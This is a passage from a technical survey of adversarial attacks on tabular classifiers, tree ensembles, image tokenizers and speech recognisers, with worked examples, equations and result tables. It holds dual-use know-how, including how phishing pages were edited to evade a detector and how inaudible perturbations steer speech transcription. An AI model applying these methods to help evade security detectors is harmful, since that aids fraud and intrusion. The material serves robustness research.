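CAPGD, CPGD's successor, adds a repair step that recomputes any column that a rule defines in terms of others. For the record with debts of 56 and 14 and a total of 66, it changes the total to 70. The application is now valid, but its score is 0.16, so the model rejects it again and the attack fails.

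Repairing the record after every small step doesn't help in this example. The attack keeps raising the credit-card debt because the gradient is computed as if the total didn't depend on it. Once the total updates automatically, each extra 1 of credit-card debt adds 0.06 to the risk score instead of subtracting 0.04.

**Projection.** A logic solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. The attacker fixes some columns, leaves others free and asks the solver to fill them in. The choice of free columns can decide whether the attack survives:

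| Record | Mortgage | Card | Total | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.40 | rejected |
| After the gradient attack | 56 | 14 | 66 | −0.24 | invalid |
| Total free | 56 | 14 | 70 | 0.16 | rejected |
| Card debt free | 56 | 10 | 66 | −0.08 | approved |
| Mortgage free | 52 | 14 | 66 | −0.32 | outside the budget |

In the 2021 paper, ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) made a neural network misclassify all 389 botnet records, but none of the altered records was valid. A mathematical solver then found a valid record near each one, and the network classified all of them correctly. On the Lending Club data, the solver found a valid record within the budget for only 2.43% of the loans, and none of those fooled the model either. CPGD produced valid records that fooled the model for 9.85% of the loans and for none of the botnet records.

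### CAPGD

Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD failed mainly because of how it searched. CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) keeps the penalties and makes four changes:

1. The first step is twice as long as the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if the loss has risen in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step wasn't halved last time.
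2. Each move also carries on part of the previous move, which helps the search keep a steady direction.
3. The attack repairs the record after every step.
4. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

With $P$ for projection into the budget, $R$ for repair and $z^{k+1}$ for the result of an ordinary gradient step, the update is

$$x^{k+1} = R\Big(P\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

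Repair comes last, so it can push a record outside the budget again. An attack therefore counts as successful only if the final record fools the model, obeys every rule and stays within the budget.

The tests covered phishing URLs, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients, with five neural-network designs for each. Simonetto and colleagues attacked records from only one class in each dataset, such as phishing URLs or loans that the model should reject. Robust accuracy here is the share of that class that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

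On phishing URLs, TabTransformer, a transformer for tables, had an accuracy of 93.6% without an attack, 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD.

CPGD's shrinking steps probably explain much of this gap. The first of its ten steps was a tenth of the budget, and each later step was a tenth of the one before. If the attack scales every gradient to the same length, all ten steps together cover only about 11% of the budget. CAPGD can cross the whole budget in its first step.

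The researchers also removed CAPGD's changes one at a time. Without the adaptive step length, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on phishing URLs was 34.6%. Removing either starting point had a much smaller effect, with robust accuracy at 11.8% or 12.6% depending on which was removed.

Repairing records after every step made a difference only on the loans, which have non-linear rules such as the instalment formula. It lowered the robust accuracy of TabNet, another transformer-based design, from 30.4% to 6.3% on that data. Later steps can make up for what an earlier repair has undone, as with rounding in images. The debt example, where they can't, is an unusually bad case.

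### Evolutionary search and botnet traffic

On botnet traffic, CAPGD did not succeed against any of the five networks. The dataset has 756 columns, 432 of which the attacker can change, and 360 relations that a valid record must satisfy. In the 2021 paper, ordinary PGD fooled the botnet detector every time but never produced a valid record, so the validity rules are probably the main obstacle.

MOEVA, the evolutionary attack from the 2021 paper, did much better. It needs the model's output probabilities and the list of rules, but no gradients:

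1. Start with many copies of the original record, which is already valid.
2. Create new records by combining columns from two parents and randomly changing some that the attacker controls.
3. Measure the probability of the correct class, the distance from the original and the total penalty for broken rules.
4. Keep the records that no other record beats on all three measures, fill any remaining places with the next best, and repeat from step 2.

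The search can therefore keep both an invalid record that fools the model and a valid one that doesn't. For the loan application, it could then combine the mortgage and total from the invalid record (56, 14, 66) with the credit-card debt from an unaltered copy. The result is 56, 10 and 66, a valid application that the model approves.

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. The table gives accuracy in per cent. VIME and STG are two more of the network designs.

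| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
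| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

CAPGD and MOEVA each succeed on some records where the other fails. Across all the tests, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where both MOEVA and BF\*, a third attack that also works by search, failed. Only MOEVA succeeded on another 953. Running CAPGD before MOEVA, as CAA does, also saves time. Against TabTransformer on phishing URLs, CAA took 17 seconds and MOEVA took 75.

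The high accuracies that remain on botnet traffic may be partly due to a short search. MOEVA ran for 100 generations in the main tests. With 1,000 generations, robust accuracy fell to zero for both VIME and RLN, the fifth design, which had kept 94.0% in the main tests. TabTransformer and STG remained robust. More gradient steps made no difference on this dataset.

### A budget too small for categories

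All these results use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Switching a one-hot category moves a record a distance of √2, or about 1.41, which exceeds the budget if the attack measures distance after encoding and leaves the zeros and ones unscaled. The 2021 paper scales every feature from 0 to 1. The example code in *TabularBench*, which uses the same attack, scales numerical columns this way and one-hot encodes categories.

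With this scaling, a budget of 0.5 is too small to switch a category or even to flip a yes/no column, which requires a change of 1. A gradient attack can shift at most 0.5/√2, or 0.35, from one category to another. That turns (0, 1, 0) into (0.35, 0.65, 0), which rounds back to the original category. But the same budget lets a numerical column move across half its range.

Simonetto and colleagues chose ℓ2 because they considered it suitable for both numerical and categorical features. But at this budget, the robust accuracies seem to measure robustness only to attacks on numerical features, so a model that relies heavily on categorical features could look more robust than it is.

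They also tried larger budgets. A budget of 1 allows one yes/no flip but no category switch, while a budget of 5 allows up to 12 category switches. On phishing URLs, STG's robust accuracy fell from 58.0% at a budget of 0.5 to 16.1% at 1 and zero at 5. On botnet traffic, TabTransformer's robust accuracy fell only to 86.5% at a budget of 5. Larger budgets also let numerical columns move further, so these results don't isolate the effect of categories.

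On the loans, STG's robust accuracy rose from 38.5% at a budget of 1 to 48.9% at a budget of 5. The larger budget includes every record that the smaller one allows, so the model can't have become safer. The search must have become less effective in the larger space.

### Testing many models

*TabularBench* uses CAA to test more than 200 models, with and without adversarial training and with several kinds of artificial training data. It also runs attacks that ignore the relations between columns, and counts invalid records as failed attacks. When the attack ignored these relations, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 8.9% to 82.5% on phishing URLs and from 7.9% to 69.5% on the loans, where 69.5% is also its accuracy without an attack.

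The benchmark adds a dataset of malicious programs with 24,222 features. Under CAA, four of the five standard models kept at least 94% accuracy, and STG stayed at its original 93%. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust, which seems too strong given the botnet results, where ten times as many generations reduced two models' accuracy from 94.0% and 40.8% to zero.

Because the benchmark attacks only one class, a model can also score well by putting nearly everything in that class. Adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing URLs from 11.0% to 91.8%. But its overall accuracy on unattacked URLs fell from 94.6% to 70.0%, and only 62.6% of those it flagged were phishing. Half the URLs in the dataset are legitimate, so the model must have flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones. TabTransformer's improvement, from 8.9% to 56.7%, is smaller but more convincing,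 since its overall accuracy on unattacked URLs stayed at 93.1%.

### CaFA's type-aware steps

CAPGD and MOEVA need someone to write down the relations. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts them automatically from the training data. The attack first changes a record while respecting column types, then uses a logic solver to make the record satisfy the relations.

The first part, TabPGD, adapts projected gradient descent to mixed columns. Each column's step is proportional to its range, so a column running from 0 to 100,000 moves 1,000 times as far as one running from 0 to 100. TabPGD rounds whole-number columns but not continuous ones. A categorical value can't change gradually, so TabPGD adds up each category's gradients from all the steps so far and picks the category with the largest total.

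TabPGD can change each numerical column by at most a thirtieth of its range, so a whole-number column with a range below 30, such as late payments from 0 to 20, can't change at all. It doesn't limit category switches. CAA's budget allows large numerical changes but no category switches, so the two attacks' success rates are comparable only when both run under the same limits.

A second procedure reduces the number of changed columns. It runs TabPGD repeatedly and after each run freezes the column with the lowest value of

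$$p_i = \frac{g_i\,\delta_i}{R_i}$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss, $\delta_i$ the change and $R_i$ the column's range. This follows Carlini and Wagner's method for the ℓ0 distance. It reduced the number of changed columns by up to half, and successful attacks changed 15% to 30% of the columns on average.

Finally, the solver Z3 adjusts the record to obey the extracted relations. CaFA lets Z3 change the least constrained columns first and uses binary search to find the smallest number it must change, up to half of the columns. Z3 doesn't check whether the record still fools the model, but changing fewer columns makes that more likely.

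### Rules mined from data

The extracted rules are denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of comparisons between two records. For the loan data, a constraint might forbid one applicant from having a larger mortgage and a larger credit-card debt than another but a smaller total.

CaFA applies each rule by comparing the altered record with a real one. For example, a real applicant has one debt of 55, a credit-card debt of 13 and a total of 68. The rule rejects the earlier invalid record of 56, 14 and 66 because both debts are larger than the real applicant's but the total is smaller. It accepts 56, 13 and 66 because the credit-card debts are equal, even though the total should be 69. To keep rule mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compare each column only with the same column in the other record. Such rules can approximate a sum by combining many thresholds, but they can't express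 it exactly.

The miner also allows each rule a violation rate of up to 1%, so that a few faulty records don't eliminate a useful rule. The quality of the resulting set is measured by completeness, the share of real test records that obey every rule, and soundness, the share of deliberately broken records that the rules reject. The researchers made the broken records by violating relations that people had identified by hand.

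On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the two measures pulled in opposite directions:

| Mined rules | Real records each rule uses | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 | 500 | 14.4% | 100% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues used the set of 5,000, which still rejects more than a tenth of real records and accepts a quarter of the broken ones. The choice of rules also affects how vulnerable a model appears. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time with a weak set of rules and about 30% with a much better, stricter set. This difference doesn't settle the dispute over whether constraints make models more robust, because the stricter set also rejects some possible records.

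In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested models on three tabular datasets, choosing CaFA for the attacks to keep the inputs valid.

### Rebuilding phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could build pages that matched their altered rows. They took 11 real phishing pages from the public archive PhishTank, all of which their detector had recognized. For each page, they computed the features, ran the attack, and edited the page and its URL by hand to match the altered row.

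One recipe called for a URL of 113 characters instead of 112, with 14 digits instead of 15, and a page containing a "mailto" command, which opens an email. Replacing a digit with a letter and adding another letter makes the first two changes. The researchers put the command in a part of the page's code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer flagged it.

The best versions of the attack succeeded on six of the 11 pages (about 55%). With so few pages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 83%.

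The mined rules did not improve this result when CaFA changed only a few columns. A real page already obeys every rule, known or unknown, so changing only a few of its features is less likely to break one.

The mined rules captured simple facts, such as that a URL can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page. A row that the solver had adjusted to fit the rules could still break one of these dependencies, and would then describe a page that nobody could build.

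## Continuous inputs to models with discrete steps

CAPGD and CaFA follow the gradient of a neural network. Many organisations instead analyse their tables with decision trees, which take continuous inputs such as income but produce outputs that change in steps. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed value. An ensemble, such as a random forest or an XGBoost model, combines the values from many trees.

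In a decision tree, a small change in income usually crosses no threshold, so the output stays the same. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. Projected gradient descent would never leave its starting point, and a tester who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly robust. The obstacle is different for text, where an attacker has no small changes to make.

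### Two trees and nine regions

Suppose a bank adds up the values from two trees and approves a loan if the total is above zero. All amounts are in thousands of euros.

- **Tree 1** gives +1 if income is at least 40. Otherwise it gives +2 if debt is at most 10, and −2 if debt is higher.
- **Tree 2** gives +1 if debt is at most 12. Otherwise it gives +1 if income is at least 45, and −2 if income is lower.

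An applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 14 scores −4. The thresholds divide income and debt into three ranges each, making nine regions, and the score is constant within each region. To reach a region with the smallest change, the attacker moves each feature only as far as the nearest edge of its new range. The table gives the score in each region, with the ℓ∞ distance from the original application in brackets.

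| | Debt above 12 | Debt above 10, up to 12 | Debt up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 40 | −4 (0) | −1 (2) | +3 (4) |
| Income from 40 to below 45 | −1 (2) | +2 (2) | +2 (4) |
| Income 45 or more | +2 (7) | +2 (7) | +2 (7) |

The smallest successful change raises income to 40 and lowers debt to 12, an ℓ∞ distance of 2. Neither is enough alone, since each leaves the score at −1. An attacker who wants to change only one feature can lower debt to 10 instead.

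Listing regions always finds the smallest change, but the list soon becomes too long. With 20 thresholds on each of ten features, there are $21^{10}$ regions, or about 17 trillion.

### Exact search by integer programming

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found the smallest change without listing every region by writing the search as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear quantity under linear conditions, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

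Each threshold gets a variable that is 0 or 1. In the loan example, $p_{40}$ is 1 if income is at least 40, and $p_{45}$ is 1 if income is at least 45. Similarly, $q_{12}$ is 1 if debt is at most 12, and $q_{10}$ is 1 if debt is at most 10. An income that reaches 45 has also reached 40, so $p_{45} \le p_{40}$, and likewise $q_{10} \le q_{12}$.

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the record ends up there. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the leaves of tree 1 and $d$, $e$ and $f$ for those of tree 2, in the order of the description above, the conditions are

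$$a+b+c=1, \qquad a = p_{40}, \qquad b \le q_{10} \le 1-c$$

$$d+e+f=1, \qquad d = q_{12}, \qquad e \le p_{45} \le 1-f$$

The model approves the loan if the leaf values add up to at least 1, since all scores here are whole numbers:

$$(a + 2b - 2c) + (d + e - 2f) \ge 1$$

The solver then minimises the ℓ∞ distance $B$ subject to

$$2p_{40} + 5p_{45} \le B, \qquad 2q_{12} + 2q_{10} \le B$$

The first sum is 0, 2 or 7, which is the change in income needed to reach each range. The second is the corresponding change in debt. The solver returns $B = 2$, with $p_{40}$ and $q_{12}$ equal to 1.

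To save time, the solver lets some variables take fractional values and calculates a lower bound on the distance in each branch of the search. If the bound is no smaller than the distance of a solution it already has, it drops the branch. The solver uses fractional values only to rule out branches, so its answer is always a real record, with no discretization gap.

If the solver finds that no solution exists, there is no adversarial example within the limits, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out. A failed gradient search can't establish this. The program can also include other linear rules, such as requiring exactly one category in a one-hot group to be 1.

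Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a positive score from a tree ensemble is NP-complete. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which yes/no variables must be set to satisfy a list of conditions, and each condition holds if at least one of three settings is right. They build one tree per condition, which outputs 1 if the condition holds and minus the number of conditions if it fails. The total is above zero only if every condition holds, so finding an input with a positive score solves the 3-SAT problem.

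In practice, the solver worked on ordinary models. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then looked for the smallest change to each of 100 digits that would make each classifier mislabel it. The boosted trees, the random forest and the neural network each mislabeled at most 0.25% of unaltered digits, but the two tree-based models could be fooled with the smallest changes under every distance measure. The neural network's advantage may be overstated, because its distances came from a gradient search that could have missed smaller changes.

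They also trained boosted trees on altered digits, with up to 28 pixels changed in each. The solver was still searching on this model after a day. The best solutions it found within an hour suggest that the model was the most robust of all to changes in a few pixels, but it was easier to fool than the original trees under the other distances.

### Faster searches

Kantchelian and colleagues also used greedy search, changing one feature at a time. In the loan example, the search immediately lowers debt to 10, giving a score of +3. Here it changes the fewest features possible but misses the smaller ℓ∞ change.

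LT-Attack (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020, *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*) starts from a record that already fools the model and moves it closer to the original. The attack describes a record by the leaf it reaches in each tree, and each step moves the record to a different leaf in one tree.

Suppose the attack starts with an income of 38 and a debt of 10. It switches tree 1 to the leaf for incomes of at least 40 and leaves tree 2 at the leaf for debts of at most 12. The record nearest to the original that reaches both leaves has an income of 40 and a debt of 12, so one step reduces the ℓ∞ distance to the original from 4 to 2. A search that changed one feature at a time would get stuck, because raising debt alone would lose the approval and raising income alone to 40 would bring the record no closer to the original.

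The table gives the average ℓ∞ change for boosted trees on three datasets, with the time per record in brackets. Features are scaled from 0 to 1. Cube is a random search that, like Square Attack, needs no gradient.

| Data | Exact search | LT-Attack | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.029 (0.24 s) | 0.056 (4.4 s) |
| Forest types | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.036 (0.96 s) |
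| Particle collisions | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.005 (0.86 s) |

On the digits, LT-Attack's changes were about twice as large as necessary. HopSkipJump, the image attack that Silva and colleagues had tried on network records, made changes 8.4 times as large as those the exact search found. HopSkipJump follows the border between approval and rejection, which in a tree model has many corners where the attack can get stuck.

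An exact search can also confirm that a defence works. For digit classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, the average smallest change was 0.270, compared with 0.014 for the standard trees.

Testers often attack the same model using thousands of records, and the successful changes tend to involve the same features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets. The features that changed in more than 5% of the examples made up less than 10% of all features.

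The method therefore searches the frequently changed features first. It fixes all the others at their original values and removes the branches that the record can no longer reach. With income fixed at 38, tree 1 only tests whether debt is at most 10, and tree 2 only tests whether it is at most 12.

Any adversarial example for the smaller trees also fools the full model, but failing to find one doesn't rule out an adversarial example for the full model. With a budget of 3, the smaller trees have no solution, although changing both income and debt by 2 fools the full model. One version of the method therefore searches the full trees whenever the search of the smaller trees fails. Cascioli and colleagues tested their approach with the exact search and with Veritas, a faster method that combines compatible leaves from different trees. On average, their approach made the attacks 7.7 times as fast.

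### Gradients from a different model

An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the tree model, then follow the network's gradient. The network approximates the tree model's steps with a slope. In the loan example, a rough imitation would learn that the score rises with income and falls with debt. An attack on the network would probably move both features in the right direction, even though the first small changes would not affect the tree model's output.

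In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tried this on XGBoost models that detect network attacks. They trained a small network to match XGBoost's output probabilities, used a version of projected gradient descent on that network to alter records, and gave the altered records to XGBoost. Since random noise can also push features across thresholds, they compared the attack with noise under the same budget.

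On traffic from internet-connected devices, with a budget of half a standard deviation per feature, the attack changed the prediction for 64.7% of the records XGBoost had classified correctly, compared with 26.1% for noise. The gap was largest, at 52 percentage points, with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations. The attack could alter every feature and did not have to keep the features consistent with each other, so many of the altered records may not represent traffic that could occur.

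The substitute doesn't have to imitate the target. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used TabPFNv2 and TabICL as substitutes. Both are transformers already trained on large numbers of artificial tables. They classify a new record by comparing it with labelled examples supplied alongside it, so an attacker needs some data but doesn't have to train a model. The researchers attacked these models with CAA, which enforces the validity rules, and tested the altered records on a random forest (RF) and XGBoost (XGB).

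The table gives the percentage of records that the tree models still classified correctly. As in Simonetto and colleagues' earlier tests, all the records come from one class, such as phishing URLs.

| Model used to make the records | Loans, RF | Loans, XGB | Phishing, RF | Phishing, XGB | Intensive care, RF | Intensive care, XGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered records) | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 49.3 | 80.4 |
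| TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 86.5 | 61.3 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| Best of five other neural networks | 6.5 | 10.2 | 76.3 | 46.6 | 11.9 | 60.8 |
| The tree model itself | 27.5 | 10.3 | 48.3 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 35.7 |

Attacks made on the two foundation models transfer to tree models, though much better on the loan data than to the random forest on phishing URLs. The foundation models were the best neural substitutes only for XGBoost on the intensive-care data. However, the best of the other networks varied between columns, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

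On the loans, records made by attacking a neural network reduced the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly reduced it only to 27.5%. A forest has no gradient for CAA to follow, so only CAA's evolutionary search can make progress. The forest's higher accuracy under direct attack must therefore be due to a weak search rather than to robustness.

### Image tokenizers

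Some neural networks also contain a discrete step. For example, a discrete image tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of codes from a finite list, which lets other models process images much as they process words. The tokenizer TiTok-BL128 represents a 256 by 256 pixel image with 128 codes, each chosen from a list of 8,192.

An encoder network first turns the image into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in its list of code vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$:

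$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|_2$$

Suppose the vectors are single numbers and the only codes are 0 and 1. A value of 0.45 is rounded to the nearest code, 0. Lowering the value to 0.1 leaves the code at 0, but raising it to 0.55 changes the code to 1. Rounding can therefore erase a large change or magnify a small one.

Where an attacker on text can replace a word directly, an attacker here has to change a code by altering the nearly continuous pixels until the encoder's vector crosses from one code to another. But the derivative of the code with respect to the vector is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the final loss doesn't reach the pixels.

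The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The model runs normally, with real codes, but the gradient calculation treats the rounding step as the identity, as if it passed each vector through unchanged:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{q_i}}$$

If a higher code value would increase the loss, the attacker changes the pixels to raise the value from 0.45. The code stays the same at 0.47 and 0.49, then jumps to 1 once the value passes 0.5. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the same method against defences that compress images or reduce their number of brightness levels. The method works because the output of such a step is close to its input.

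Another option is to attack the vectors before rounding. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, search for the perturbation that moves them furthest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\|_2^2$$

This attack needs only the encoder, not the correct label, the list of codes or the model that uses them. In one example, the researchers moved a train photograph's vectors towards those of a panda photograph. A language model given the resulting codes described a panda in a zoo, although the attack had not used the language model.

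Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested both approaches on FuseLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space and uses TiTok codes. Its accuracy without an attack was 93.6% on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. AutoAttack on the whole model, with the straight-through estimator, reduced this to 2.6% under a budget of 2/255 and to 0.0% under 4/255. The attack on the vectors alone reduced it to 70.5% and 37.6% under the same budgets.

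The weaker attack, with a budget of 2/255, changed an average of 118 of the 128 codes even in images that FuseLIP still classified correctly. Many codes may be close enough in meaning to replace one another, so the number of changed codes is a poor measure of damage.

To make the tokenizers more robust, Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained the encoder to give altered images nearly the same vectors as the original encoder gives the unaltered versions. They left the list of codes and the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for FuseLIP and for UniTok, a tokenizer that can classify images by matching them with text.

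| Budget in training | FuseLIP, Imagenette: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | UniTok, ImageNet: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 93.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 91.8% | 63.6% | 36.6% | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 89.6% | 69.0% | 48.8% | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 87.0% | 71.4% | 51.0% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 83.4% | 66.6% | 50.0% | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

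For FuseLIP, training with a budget of 12/255 gave the best robust accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.6 percentage points. With the same budget, UniTok's accuracy fell by 16.9 points on ImageNet, where the classes are harder to tell apart. Training with 16/255 made both models less accurate than training with 12/255, with or without an attack.

### Thermometer encoding and gradient masking

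Thermometer encoding, an early defence by Buckman and colleagues, put a discrete step at the start of the network. It replaces each brightness value with a row of $l$ zeros and ones, where position $k$ is 1 if the brightness is above $k/l$. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The aim was to stop many small changes from adding up as they do in a linear classifier.

An attacker can still change most of the encoded values. Ten levels have nine thresholds between them, from 0.1 to 0.9, so a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) can push roughly 56% of evenly spread brightness values across a threshold. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes the method as essentially rounding pixels, with a more elaborate encoding meant to break gradient descent. It concludes that rounding is unlikely to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers.

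The defence nevertheless looked strong at first, when Buckman and colleagues tested it with LS-PGA, a gradient attack on a relaxed version of the encoded pixels. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, the encoding alone gave 50% robust accuracy. Adversarial training with the same attack raised this to 80%, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reached without the encoding.

Athalye and colleagues broke it with a more general version of the straight-through estimator. They kept the real encoding in the forward pass, but replaced each jump with a ramp that rises steadily above the threshold when calculating gradients. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the model without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% for the adversarially trained model. The second model was less robust than one with ordinary adversarial training, because it had been trained against only a weak attack.

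This is gradient masking, where an attacker gets no useful gradient from a model but adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, including a black-box attack doing better than a white-box attack, even though a white-box attacker has strictly more information. This happened in Buckman and colleagues' own results, where adversarial examples made on another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

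Other warning signs are that a single gradient step works better than many, that random sampling finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or that a larger perturbation budget doesn't help the attack. With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on gradient masking, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

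Testing a model only with the attack used in its training is misleading even when gradients are available. After training with a budget of 4/255, UniTok kept 62.5% accuracy on ImageNet when Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked only its vectors with the same budget, but its accuracy was 10.5% under AutoAttack.

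## Sound, time series and graphs

If the methods for attacking images, text and tables depend mainly on whether features are continuous and whether they have neighbours, the methods for other data should too. Sound and time series are continuous and ordered in time, so image methods should also work on them. Graphs are discrete, and their nodes have neighbours but don't lie on a grid, so attacks on them should resemble attacks on text.

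### Speech recognition and masking

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure values, often 16,000 for each second of speech. The values are rounded to levels so closely spaced that attackers can treat them as continuous. Neighbouring values are more similar in low-pitched sounds than in high-pitched ones. At that rate, a 200 Hz tone has 80 values per cycle, so each is close to the next, while a 4,000 Hz tone has only four, such as 0, 1, 0 and −1.

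The attacker chooses a sentence and uses the gradient to change the audio so that the loss for that transcription falls. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2018 with an ℓ∞ budget, and most listeners could hear the added noise. An ℓ∞ budget allows as much noise in a pause as during a loud vowel, although people notice it far more in the pause.

Later attacks use masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one. Frequency masking hides sounds close in pitch to the loud one, and temporal masking hides sounds shortly before or after it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) uses the kind of hearing model used in MP3 compression, and *Disappeared Command* (2022) uses both kinds of masking.

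Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used frequency masking alone. Their attack has four steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 values, or 0.128 seconds, and measure the strength of each frequency in each window.
2. From the loud frequencies, calculate a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for every frequency $k$. An added sound below the threshold should be inaudible.
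3. Find a perturbation that produces the chosen sentence within an ℓ∞ budget, and gradually shrink the budget.
4. Drop the ℓ∞ budget, and minimise the transcription loss plus a penalty for exceeding the thresholds.

With $p_\delta(k)$ for the perturbation's level in decibels and $K$ for the number of frequencies, the penalty in each window is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\big)$$

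Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 50, 40 and 20 decibels, and the perturbation reaches 45, 43 and 10. Only the middle frequency is over its threshold, by 3 decibels, so the penalty is 1. The 45-decibel perturbation at the first frequency adds nothing to the penalty, though the same level at the third would be plainly audible.

Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise the penalty from the start, so in step 3 they first look for a small perturbation. In step 4, they increase the penalty's weight while the attack works and reduce it when the attack fails.

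The researchers tested the attack on Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, with 1,000 audiobook clips. The target for each clip was a different sentence of about the same length, and Lingvo's transcripts of all 1,000 altered clips matched their targets exactly. They then recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones to clips from a sample of 100.

| | Unaltered clip | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with masking |
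|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Listeners judged it identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When listeners had to pick the more natural of two clips, they chose the original over the masked version 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The changes are therefore slightly audible, but someone who hears only the altered clip has little reason to suspect it.

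None of these clips worked when the researchers simulated playing them in a room, because echoes change every value in the recording. To counter this, they averaged the gradient over many randomly generated rooms, much as the gradient for a printed patch is averaged over many possible conditions. Combined with masking, this raised the success rate in new simulated rooms to about 50%, but 83% of listeners heard noise in the clips, compared with 6% for unaltered clips.

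Qin and colleagues found that louder perturbations survived the simulated rooms better. Protopopov (2026) reports in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that measures to make the perturbation less noticeable also tended to increase its robustness, although they required much more computation. The two findings are compatible if some ways of hiding a perturbation do more than lower its volume.

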